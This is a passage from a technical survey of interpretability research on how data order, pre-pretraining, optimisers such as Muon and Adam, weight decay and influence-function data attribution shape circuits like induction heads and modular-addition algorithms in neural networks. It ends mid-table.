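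*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading without requiring circuits to compete. For a model trained on a limited set of tasks, the best solution is to memorise them. A simplified version of that solution happens to approximate the general one, so the model generalises before it has finished fitting its data, and stops generalising as it fits the data more closely. In both accounts, in-context learning is a stage on the way to a different final solution. The mathematical account doesn't by itself predict the switch in the first layer, and the circuit account has only been shown in detail for one small task. Neither shows that large language models lose in-context learning, and those models train on data with the rare items and skewed frequencies that slowed the fading in the 2023 work.

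### Formal derivations before any text

Developers can also train a model on a different kind of data first. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal logic before any English, a stage they call pre-pretraining. A program built derivations from 247 rule patterns. To derive "Q or P", for example, it might use the premises "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". The model had to produce the next step given the premises, the goal and the steps so far.

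After 2.5 billion tokens of this, the researchers discarded the parts tied to the logical vocabulary and kept the rest of the 254-million-parameter network. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Three other models had the same language training, but one started from random parameters, one was first trained on nested brackets, and one was first trained on procedures such as sorting.

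| First stage | Average on 17 language tasks | Perplexity | Relative drop in average with 40% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 | 24.7% |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 | 22.0% |
| Procedures | 76.8% | 11.09 | 31.6% |
| Logic | 87.4% | 11.07 | 14.4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The logic and bracket models both have about 1% lower perplexity than the ordinary model. All four models ended with similar scores on BLiMP. The case for logic therefore depends on the 17 tasks, which cover skills such as word forms and reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the pre-pretrained models reached 80%, which could favour those models over the ordinary one.

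They also report that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model. The ordinary model finished at 77.3%, so if both figures refer to the same average, it must have reached 80% earlier and then dropped. With swings of that size and only one full-length run per condition, the difference in tokens could be quite different in another run.

The logic model's layers fell into more clearly separated groups, each with similar activations, and its activations varied along fewer directions. These differences lasted through the language training. In shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, the patterns of similarity between layers were consistent across three seeds. The logic model also matched the intact ordinary model even after pruning removed about a third of its weights, which is a further sign that it is organised differently.

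Cheng and colleagues showed that an early stage equal in size to 2.5% of the later text can have lasting effects on a network, without identifying the circuit or mechanism behind the benefit. A head that learned to track variables in derivations might later track people in a story, but they did not look for such a head, or ablate one to see whether the higher scores depended on it.

### One task before another

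In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) connected the order of the data to particular model components. They trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last letter of a five-letter string. Four solved examples, such as "kqzbn:k", showed which task applied. In the balanced curriculum, both tasks were equally common throughout training. In the imbalanced one, 90% of sequences were copy-last at first, and that share gradually fell to 50%.

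All 100 models with the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new sequences of both kinds. Only 22 of 100 balanced models reached 90% accuracy on both, and the others mostly memorised the 20,000 training sequences. The researchers compared the internals of the successful models by replacing the second attention block's output with its average:

| Accuracy without the second attention block | Copy-first | Copy-last |
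|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

Balanced models need the attention block for both tasks, while imbalanced models need it only for copy-first. A model that always copied the last letter would also get the scores in the second row, because the first and last letters match in about one string in 50. So this ablation alone can't distinguish a dedicated copy-last circuit from a default that the attention block overrides.

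In an activation patching experiment, Bruijns and colleagues changed the examples in the context to indicate the other task, then restored one component's activity from the original run. In balanced models, restoring the input to the second block's keys recovered both tasks completely. In imbalanced models, restoring that input mainly recovered copy-first, while restoring the input to the second MLP mainly recovered copy-last. Each component also contributed a little to the other task, so the circuits are separable but overlap.

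The separation affected whether refusal spread between tasks when the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse one task by producing a special token. Imbalanced models rarely refused the other task, while balanced models often did, especially early in fine-tuning, even though 10% of the fine-tuning data came from the task they were meant to keep. Patching showed that refusal used the same components that had solved the tasks before, which explains how a shared pathway could spread it.

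Across many training settings, models with more specialised circuits refused the wrong task less often. These included a few models that had specialised despite being trained on balanced data. This supports the explanation, though the curriculum could also affect refusals in other ways. A stronger test would keep the data balanced and separate the circuits by some other means.

A second experiment used short profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The share of training profiles that broke the rules stayed at 40% for one group of models and rose from 5% to 80% for another. After fine-tuning on correct profiles alone, both groups wrote profiles that almost never broke the rules. But on prompts designed to trigger a specific rule, the models that had started with mostly correct profiles gave less probability to forbidden answers. They also relied more on first-layer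 attention to the word that triggers the rule, and blocking that attention harmed them more. Here the curriculum concentrated one rule's processing in an early layer, which is a different effect from giving two tasks separate pathways. Bruijns and colleagues have not tested either effect in a large language model, where a developer would first have to decide which of many overlapping tasks to teach early.

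## Optimisers and weight decay: modular addition and Muon

A developer can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, without changing the data. To test whether this affects which circuit forms, researchers need a task whose circuits they can recognise. The best-understood such task is modular addition, in which a small network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock.

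### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and every update used all of it. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 updates. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

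The finished network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency k, the number n sits at 360° × kn/113. With k = 14, the sum 50 + 80 works like this:

1. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle. Here 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a matching formula for the sine. This gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The number 17 sits at that angle.
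3. The output layer scores every candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point, so 17 scores 1.

One frequency is not enough, because 25 sits only 3.2° away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
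|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained with other random seeds, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar method in a diffusion model that gives its answers as images.

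### The circuit forms before the jump

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to track it through training with two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an ability appears:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to do the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs without the key frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

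| Stage | Updates | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement comes when the network loses its memorised answers, thousands of updates after the circuit begins to form. Until then, memorisation adds noise to the answers for unseen pairs. Filtering out the frequencies the circuit doesn't use improved the network's performance on the task even before it had grokked.

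These measures have the same weakness as the early signals in Pythia, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest excluded loss. It doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but it only helps someone who already expects the network to add by rotation. Nanda and colleagues also had no threshold for predicting when grokking would happen.

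### The part weight decay plays

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay coefficient λ of 1, so the decay multiplied each parameter by 1 − ηλ = 0.999 at every update. At that rate, a parameter with zero gradient halves in about 690 updates.

Once the network has memorised the training pairs, its loss is close to zero and the loss gradient is small. But memorising about 3,830 separate answers takes larger parameters than computing them with a few rotations that work for every pair. Weight decay therefore pushes the network towards the rotation circuit, which can keep training loss low with smaller parameters. The sum of squared parameters fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes grokking as a competition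 between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

Several of Nanda and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Without weight decay, the network did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit did not form. A modulus of 53 gives far fewer pairs, so memorising them should require smaller weights. At that modulus, networks trained with a weight decay of 1 never generalised, but those with a decay of 5 did. At modulus 113, networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately.

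Replacing weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also produced grokking at two of the three dropout rates tested. A penalty on the absolute values of the parameters never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty favours solutions that use only a few neurons, whereas the rotation algorithm has to be spread across many.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

For a weight matrix W with gradient G, the SGD update from the opening section is W ← W − η G. Adam first updates its two running averages, M for the gradient and S for its squared entries, and then the weights:

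M ← β₁ M + (1 − β₁) G

S ← β₂ S + (1 − β₂) G²

W ← W − η M / (√S + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The squaring, square root and division apply to each entry separately, so an entry with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW, the version that Nanda and colleagues used, also multiplies W by 1 − ηλ at each update.

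Muon, which its developers released in 2024, works on the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction v, writes along another direction u, and has a strength σ:

M = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions. The strengths are the matrix's singular values. Muon averages the gradient as Adam does, keeps the directions of M, and sets every nonzero strength to 1:

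W ← W − η (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

In practice, a few rounds of matrix multiplication approximate this step. To see how the rules differ, suppose the first gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its strength is 3 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

| Rule | Rows of the first step, before scaling by η | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
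| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam makes the entries equal, which here eliminates the weaker direction, whereas Muon makes the directions equal. Developers normally use Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network and Adam for the embeddings and output layer, so a "Muon-trained" language model is partly trained with Adam. Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon at scale.

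### Optimisers on modular addition

Which optimiser groks fastest depends on its settings. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tuned each optimiser separately and found that plain SGD reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs in a median of 800 updates, within the range of Adam and Muon. SGD's best run combined a low weight decay of 0.0025 with a learning rate of 0.3, so weight decay shrank the parameters by 0.075% per update, close to the 0.1% in Nanda and colleagues' runs. The answer also depends on whether "fastest" means first reaching a given accuracy or staying above it. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) reports that at a high learning rate, AdamW fell back below 90% accuracy 58 to 82 times after first passing 95%, compared with 11 to 15 times for Muon.

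Speed does not show which circuit a network has learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found that changing the training settings could produce different circuits for this task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) narrows down why one such change, rescaling the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights, alters the finished circuit. Adam's division nearly cancels any constant rescaling, but this setup adds the weight decay to the gradient before that division, so rescaling only the gradient changes the balance between the two. When the researchers rescaled both together, the network formed the same circuit as in ordinary training.

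Changing the update rule can therefore change the circuit even when the data stay the same, at least in a network that adds modulo 31. The circuit became concentrated during the delay before generalisation, so a developer who wanted to influence it would have to act before accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

### Learning features in order or together

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies an effect of the optimiser that does not depend on weight decay. Gradient descent often learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later. This is a form of simplicity bias, since the network passes through simple solutions before reaching complicated ones. The paper shows theoretically that a simplified Muon, with exact singular values and no momentum, does not have this bias.

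The theory concerns networks of two linear layers. Let s be the strength of a feature in the data, and let the network represent it by a product uv, with loss ½(s − uv)². If u and v start equal, then

gradient descent: du/dt = u (s − u²)

simplified Muon: du/dt = 1 until u² = s

Take two features with s = 4 and s = 1, and start u at 0.01 for both. Under gradient descent, the stronger feature reaches half its final value at time 1.3, when the weaker one has reached only 0.1% of its own. The weaker feature gets halfway at time 4.6. Under simplified Muon, both products grow as roughly t². The weaker feature is complete at time 1, when the stronger one is a quarter of the way there, and the stronger one finishes at time 2. (Only the order is comparable between the rules, because their units of time differ.)

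Under gradient descent, a feature grows at a rate proportional to its size, u, so a small feature stays small for a long time. The toy model of induction heads has a plateau for a similar reason. Muon's update rule removes the plateau, so features are no longer learned in a set order.

Dragutinović and colleagues derived a similar result for attention heads, using simplified attention without the softmax. Gradient descent strengthened one head at a time, while simplified Muon strengthened all of them together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent used two and Muon used all 20.

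### Where learning together does harm

Three experiments tested how this affects the finished solution. In one, small image networks learned to classify handwritten digits from images with a bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated a different digit, the SGD network mostly predicted the handwritten digit, while the Muon network mostly predicted the one indicated by the pixel. Making the pixel brighter turned it into the stronger feature, and SGD then did worse than Muon. Whether it helps to learn strong features first therefore depends on whether those features are the right ones.

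Another experiment had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs, all connected through one shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers on the other 35. Its shared layer used about four directions, as many as the task requires. The Muon network's shared layer used many more, which suggests that it had stored the pairings separately.

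In the remaining experiment, a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The test was a step of −2, as in 1, 7, 5, 3. The model trained with SGD predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, and relied more on one head than the other. The model trained with Muon predicted the −2 sequences poorly and used its heads more equally.

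Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a failure to share one mechanism between related cases. They did not ablate the heads, and Muon also failed when each layer had only one head, so splitting the work between heads cannot be the whole explanation. A better test of the role of order used AdamW, which normally failed on the cycle task too. When they activated the weights gradually during AdamW training, one head after another, the model did better on the unseen step, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. Presenting the step sizes to Muon in stages did not help.

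SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers used the loss function that language models use, when they added layer normalisation (which rescales activations inside the network), and when they added MLPs. Ordinary language models have all three. The cycle experiment shows that an optimiser can prevent a network from finding a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect that switching a language model from Adam to Muon would do so.

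### Muon and Adam in GPT-2

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared the two optimisers on GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters. They held the architecture, web text and number of training tokens fixed and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They left out SGD because it trains such models poorly.

They tested the models on text with typing errors, then fine-tuned them on three sets of instructions, using Adam for all models. They also computed the effective rank of each layer's activations, which estimates how many independent directions they use. The effective rank equals exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

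| | 124M, Adam | 124M, Muon | 354M, Adam | 354M, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with typing errors | 39.70 | 37.89 | 33.64 | 31.92 |
| Perplexity after tuning on Alpaca | 16.25 | 15.12 | 12.53 | 12.23 |
| Perplexity after tuning on Dolly | 8.99 | 8.61 | 7.85 | 7.62 |
| Perplexity after tuning on WizardLM | 51.91 | 45.75 | 27.28 | 26.68 |
| Effective rank, average over layers | 11.12 | 16.00 | 28.34 | 29.67 |

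Muon did better on every measure of perplexity. On the misspelt text, its advantage was about 5% at both model sizes. In the smaller model, this advantage was far larger than the variation between three seeds. The fine-tuning results for the smaller model are less certain, because the differences on Dolly and WizardLM are smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. The larger model had one run per optimiser.

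It is harder to tell whether these models are more *robust*. Muon usually learns faster, so with the same number of tokens it may produce a better language model, which would also do better on misspelt text. Ruan and colleagues' results tables do not give perplexity on clean text, so readers cannot tell from them how much the errors worsen each model's performance. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss on clean text would separate robustness from general quality.

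They do compare Adam and Muon at equal loss in their theory, for a simple classifier. Each class has a component that it shares with related classes and a component of its own, as a beagle shares some features with all dogs. If both components are equally strong and each group has nine classes, the classifier's outputs weight differences between groups 10 times as heavily as differences within them under Adam, and 3.2 times as heavily under Muon. The more even weighting gives Muon a larger margin between the right class and its closest competitor.

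### Why the two studies can both be right

The two Muon studies largely agree that Muon spreads learning over more directions inside a network, and *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) found the same in the gradients of attention layers. The two studies differ on whether this is good, mainly because they test different things. Dragutinović and colleagues built tasks based on one compact rule, where extra directions are a sign that the network has not learned the rule. Ruan and colleagues used web text, which contains many patterns, so the extra directions may hold useful detail.

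They also use different baselines. The evidence against Muon comes mostly from comparisons with SGD, while the language-model evidence for it comes from comparisons with Adam, which also failed on the cycle task. Ruan and colleagues could include SGD only for image classifiers. On corrupted images, Muon barely beat SGD in a convolutional network (32.2% accuracy against 31.9%) but clearly beat it in a vision transformer (55.8% against 49.2%).

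None of these language-model results identifies a circuit. Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use, not what the network computes with them. The gap between optimisers also shrank from 44% in the smaller GPT-2 to 5% in the larger one. Work on larger models has mostly measured performance. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and found little penalty for fine-tuning with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining.

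Models with similar performance could still use different mechanisms. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs in which the best losses under Muon and AdamW differed by at most 0.012, yet the loss around Muon's solutions was 1.2 to 2.8 times flatter by one measure. Induction heads would be a practical place to look for a difference in circuits, since the prefix-matching score takes little compute and the formula for when they form does not include the optimiser. Researchers could train two language models from the same initial parameters on the same batches, one with Adam and one with Muon, and compare their induction heads at checkpoints with equal loss.

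## Tracing an attention head to the training samples that build it

A new curriculum or optimiser affects every part of a network at once. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan instead start from a single attention head and search the training data for the samples that strengthen it. They do this with influence functions, which estimate what one training sample contributes to a model. They then retrain the model without those samples, or with extra copies of them, to see whether the head forms later or sooner.

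### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a sample's contribution is to retrain the model without it, but testing a million samples would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from a model that has already been trained. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the training data, and give one sample z a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

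At the old minimum, the gradient of R is zero, so only the extra term moves the parameters. They shift until the pull from z balances the resistance from the rest of the data:

H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The effect on any measurable quantity f, such as the loss on a test sentence, follows from the chain rule. Per unit of ε, it is

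I(z, f) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has two parameters, and f rises by 1 when either of them rises by 1. Sample A pushes only the first parameter, with strength 2, and sample B pushes only the second, with strength 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's influence is 2/4 = 0.5 and B's is 1/1 = 1. A has less influence because the rest of the data holds the first parameter more tightly in place. Without the Hessian, A would look twice as influential as B.

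For a model with 14 million parameters, H has about 200 trillion entries, far too many to store or invert. A method called K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time. For a layer that computes y = Wx, it uses two small matrices, A for how the inputs x vary together and S for how the gradients at the outputs do:

H ≈ A ⊗ S, so H⁻¹ ≈ A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For the query and key weights of one head in Pythia 160M, the exact matrix would have 9.7 billion entries, while A and S together have about 600,000. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the main directions of this approximation but re-estimates the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

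In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to only the MLP weights of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They warned that the derivation assumes training has reached a unique minimum, which doesn't happen with language models. In practice, the formula estimates how the parameters would respond to z if the parameters and the model's outputs also had to stay close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits. Chen, Luo and Pan wanted to explain that formation, so the retraining experiments are much more important than the derivation.

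### Scoring a head instead of the whole model

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* changes the formula in two ways:

- **The quantity f is a score of the head's function, not a test loss.** For an induction head, the researchers feed the model repeated random tokens and measure how much the head's own output raises the logit of the token that copying would predict. For a previous-token head, they measure its average attention to the preceding token.
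- **Gradients and curvature cover only the head's own parameters.** For a previous-token head, these are the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. For an induction head, they also include the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies.

With h marking the restriction to the head, the influence of a sample is

I(z) = −∇ₕf · Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z)

A positive score means that more weight on z should strengthen the head. The researchers treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on their product and changing one alters the effect of changing the other.

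Leaving out the rest of the network greatly reduces the compute needed, but it also means the score excludes indirect effects. For example, a sample can help an induction head by improving the previous-token head that feeds it.

### Deleting and duplicating samples

Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the official settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often. In each model they chose a strong induction head and found its formation window, the period when its prefix-matching score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. They then scored every training sample in that window.

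| Model | Window (steps) | Samples scored | Samples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) |

The paper says the interventions cover at most 10% of samples, but the duplication in the largest model slightly exceeds that. Deletion in that model used 80,000 samples.

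The researchers deleted a sample by masking its gradient so that it had no effect on the parameters. They duplicated samples by inserting extra copies at a chosen step, such as step 900 in the 14M model. In control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples.

Deleting the highest-scoring samples made the induction head form later or more weakly, and duplicating them made it form earlier. Deleting random samples made almost no difference, and adding random samples helped less than adding high-scoring ones. Previous-token heads responded in the same way. So the estimates identify samples that affect how a head forms, despite Grosse and colleagues' doubts.

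To test whether any repetitive text has this effect, the researchers built a stricter control whose inserted samples matched the chosen ones in their repeated two- and three-token sequences, domain and entropy. The samples chosen by influence still worked better than these, and better than samples chosen with a score that measured only the head's attention and ignored what it copied.

In the 14M model, the top samples for different induction heads overlapped heavily, and deleting or duplicating one head's samples also changed the other heads' induction scores. No head's score changed by more than about 0.1. The heads in the 160M model responded less uniformly, with one head's score falling by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. Tracking a single head in the larger model could therefore be misleading about how the mechanism as a whole changed.

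### What the influential samples contain

The top samples, which include LaTeX, XML, program code, database rows and strings of apparent garbage, are full of long-range repetition. One is an XML file of colour settings in which each colour has several lines of encoded data, mostly identical to those for the previous colour. A person cleaning a training set might well discard such a file, but it gives a head that copies repeated sequences many examples to learn from.

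Influence is unevenly distributed across training samples. In the 14M model, the top 10% of samples with positive scores account for up to half of the total positive score.

The researchers also scored samples for OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the 14M Pythia model. The top samples for the OLMo models look more abstract than Pythia's and include alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of near-identical search phrases. The researchers did not retrain either OLMo model, so they did not test whether these samples make the heads form faster.

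*Under the Influence* (November 2026) gives further reason not to read too much into such lists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that showed a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a certain fact. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives, which a standard keyword search found every time.

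Many of the other top sentences were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues also found that EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction gave no clear improvement over plain K-FAC. They tested influence on a model's outputs, not on a head's function, so their percentages don't carry over to induction heads. But their results show that influential samples may lack the property a researcher is looking for.

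### Synthetic samples

If repetition is what matters, a developer should be able to generate text that supplies it. Chen, Luo and Pan took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the 14M model and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to extract about 900 templates of their structure. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each template to generate new text of the same form. The researchers inserted this text shortly before or during the formation window and compared induction scores at the end of the training interval.

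| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Templates from the smallest model thus worked in a model more than ten times its size. The 160M model's own templates raised its score only to 0.521. This is encouraging for finding useful data with a small model, though it is a single comparison. Loss on ordinary text and recall of facts stayed about the same in the three models tested.

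In the 14M model, synthetic text beat the best natural samples at up to 50,000 samples, but the natural samples did better at 100,000. The researchers think this is because the synthetic text's templates run out of variety. Spreading natural samples over several hundred steps worked better than inserting them all at once.

### Earlier, but not stronger

The runs with deleted samples and the runs with duplicated samples eventually reached similar induction scores, so the interventions changed how fast the heads formed much more than what finally formed. Likewise, a 10% higher score from synthetic data at the end of a short interval may only mean that the head formed sooner.

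Induction heads are hard to prevent because so much of the data supports them. When the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples within the window, each update averaged over about 50 samples instead of 1,024, yet the score still rose noticeably. The formula given earlier for the formation date would predict that the head needs about three times as many updates to form at that batch size, so the masking would delay it rather than prevent it. The researchers conclude that support for the head accumulates steadily and that high-influence samples make it form sooner.

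Şahin and colleagues did change the outcome by leaving completions of repeated bigrams out of the loss. In their altered model, only one of 128 heads ever passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Their intervention lasted for the whole run, covered more of the data and targeted individual tokens. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, for instance by deleting the top 10% of samples for a whole run.

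The timing of an intervention matters too. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that giving repeated patterns more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. The useful samples themselves can come from anywhere in the corpus. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, all the replacements worked better than random ones. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result, because Chen, Luo and Pan changed where the samples came from but kept the point at which the model saw them fixed.

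A sample's influence can reverse during training. In a toy network that Lee and colleagues trained on facts about living things, the "dog" sample helped the network learn about sparrows while the network was learning to separate animals from plants. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same sample made learning about sparrows harder.

### In-context learning moves with the heads

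Deleting the influential samples also weakened in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened it. Chen, Luo and Pan used nearly the same measure as Olsson and colleagues. They present the result as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

The researchers controlled which samples the model saw, so the evidence about the data's effect is causal. The evidence about the heads is less direct, because repetitive text could also improve later predictions through other components. The measure also mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed a similar measure using only positions where copying could not supply the next token, the sudden improvement disappeared even in the ordinary model. The experiments therefore support linking induction heads only to the use of repetition in long texts.

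### From a head to a decision to refuse

The method needs a head, neuron or feature with a known function that researchers can score. Researchers may not know the circuit behind a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) instead fits a simple regression to the behaviour and traces changes in the regression to fine-tuning examples.

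They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For thousands of prompts, they recorded the activity X of 75 sparse-autoencoder features and the log-probability Y of an answer beginning "I can't". The regression weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ keeps the weights from growing too large. Each weight describes how strongly one feature predicts refusal when the others are held fixed. The researchers then took 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they simulated one gradient step, measured the changes in X and Y, and calculated the change in W. This avoids the inverse Hessian, but a single step says little about how examples interact over a whole fine-tuning run.

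The scores showed that training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" shifted a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended. The training also had side effects, shifting a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright questions towards compliance.

Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with and without the pairs that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features. Another language model judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

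| Fine-tuning data | Correct decisions | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without pairs selected by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Without pairs selected by human review of the scores | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review of the scores reduced unnecessary refusals while keeping nearly all the justified ones. But the gain over using all 200 pairs was nine answers out of 200, with one training run per condition. The experiment also lacked a control that removed the same number of random pairs, the kind of control that made the evidence for induction heads convincing. The regression describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always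 predicting compliance.

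## Reweighting data to reach a chosen internal structure

Chen, Luo and Pan started from an attention head and searched for the samples that strengthen it. In *Patterning* (January 2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus instead choose a change inside the model and calculate how much weight each piece of training data should get to produce it. The method relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, such as neural networks.

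### How much slack a solution has

Suppose training has reached parameters w* at which the loss is at least as low as anywhere nearby. Many nearby settings will be almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of those whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the local learning coefficient λ measures how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

An extra logarithmic factor sometimes appears, but it does not affect λ. Halving a very small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^−λ. Four losses with only two parameters, x and y, show how this works:

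| Loss near the minimum | Area with excess loss below 0.01 | Below 0.005 | Ratio | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
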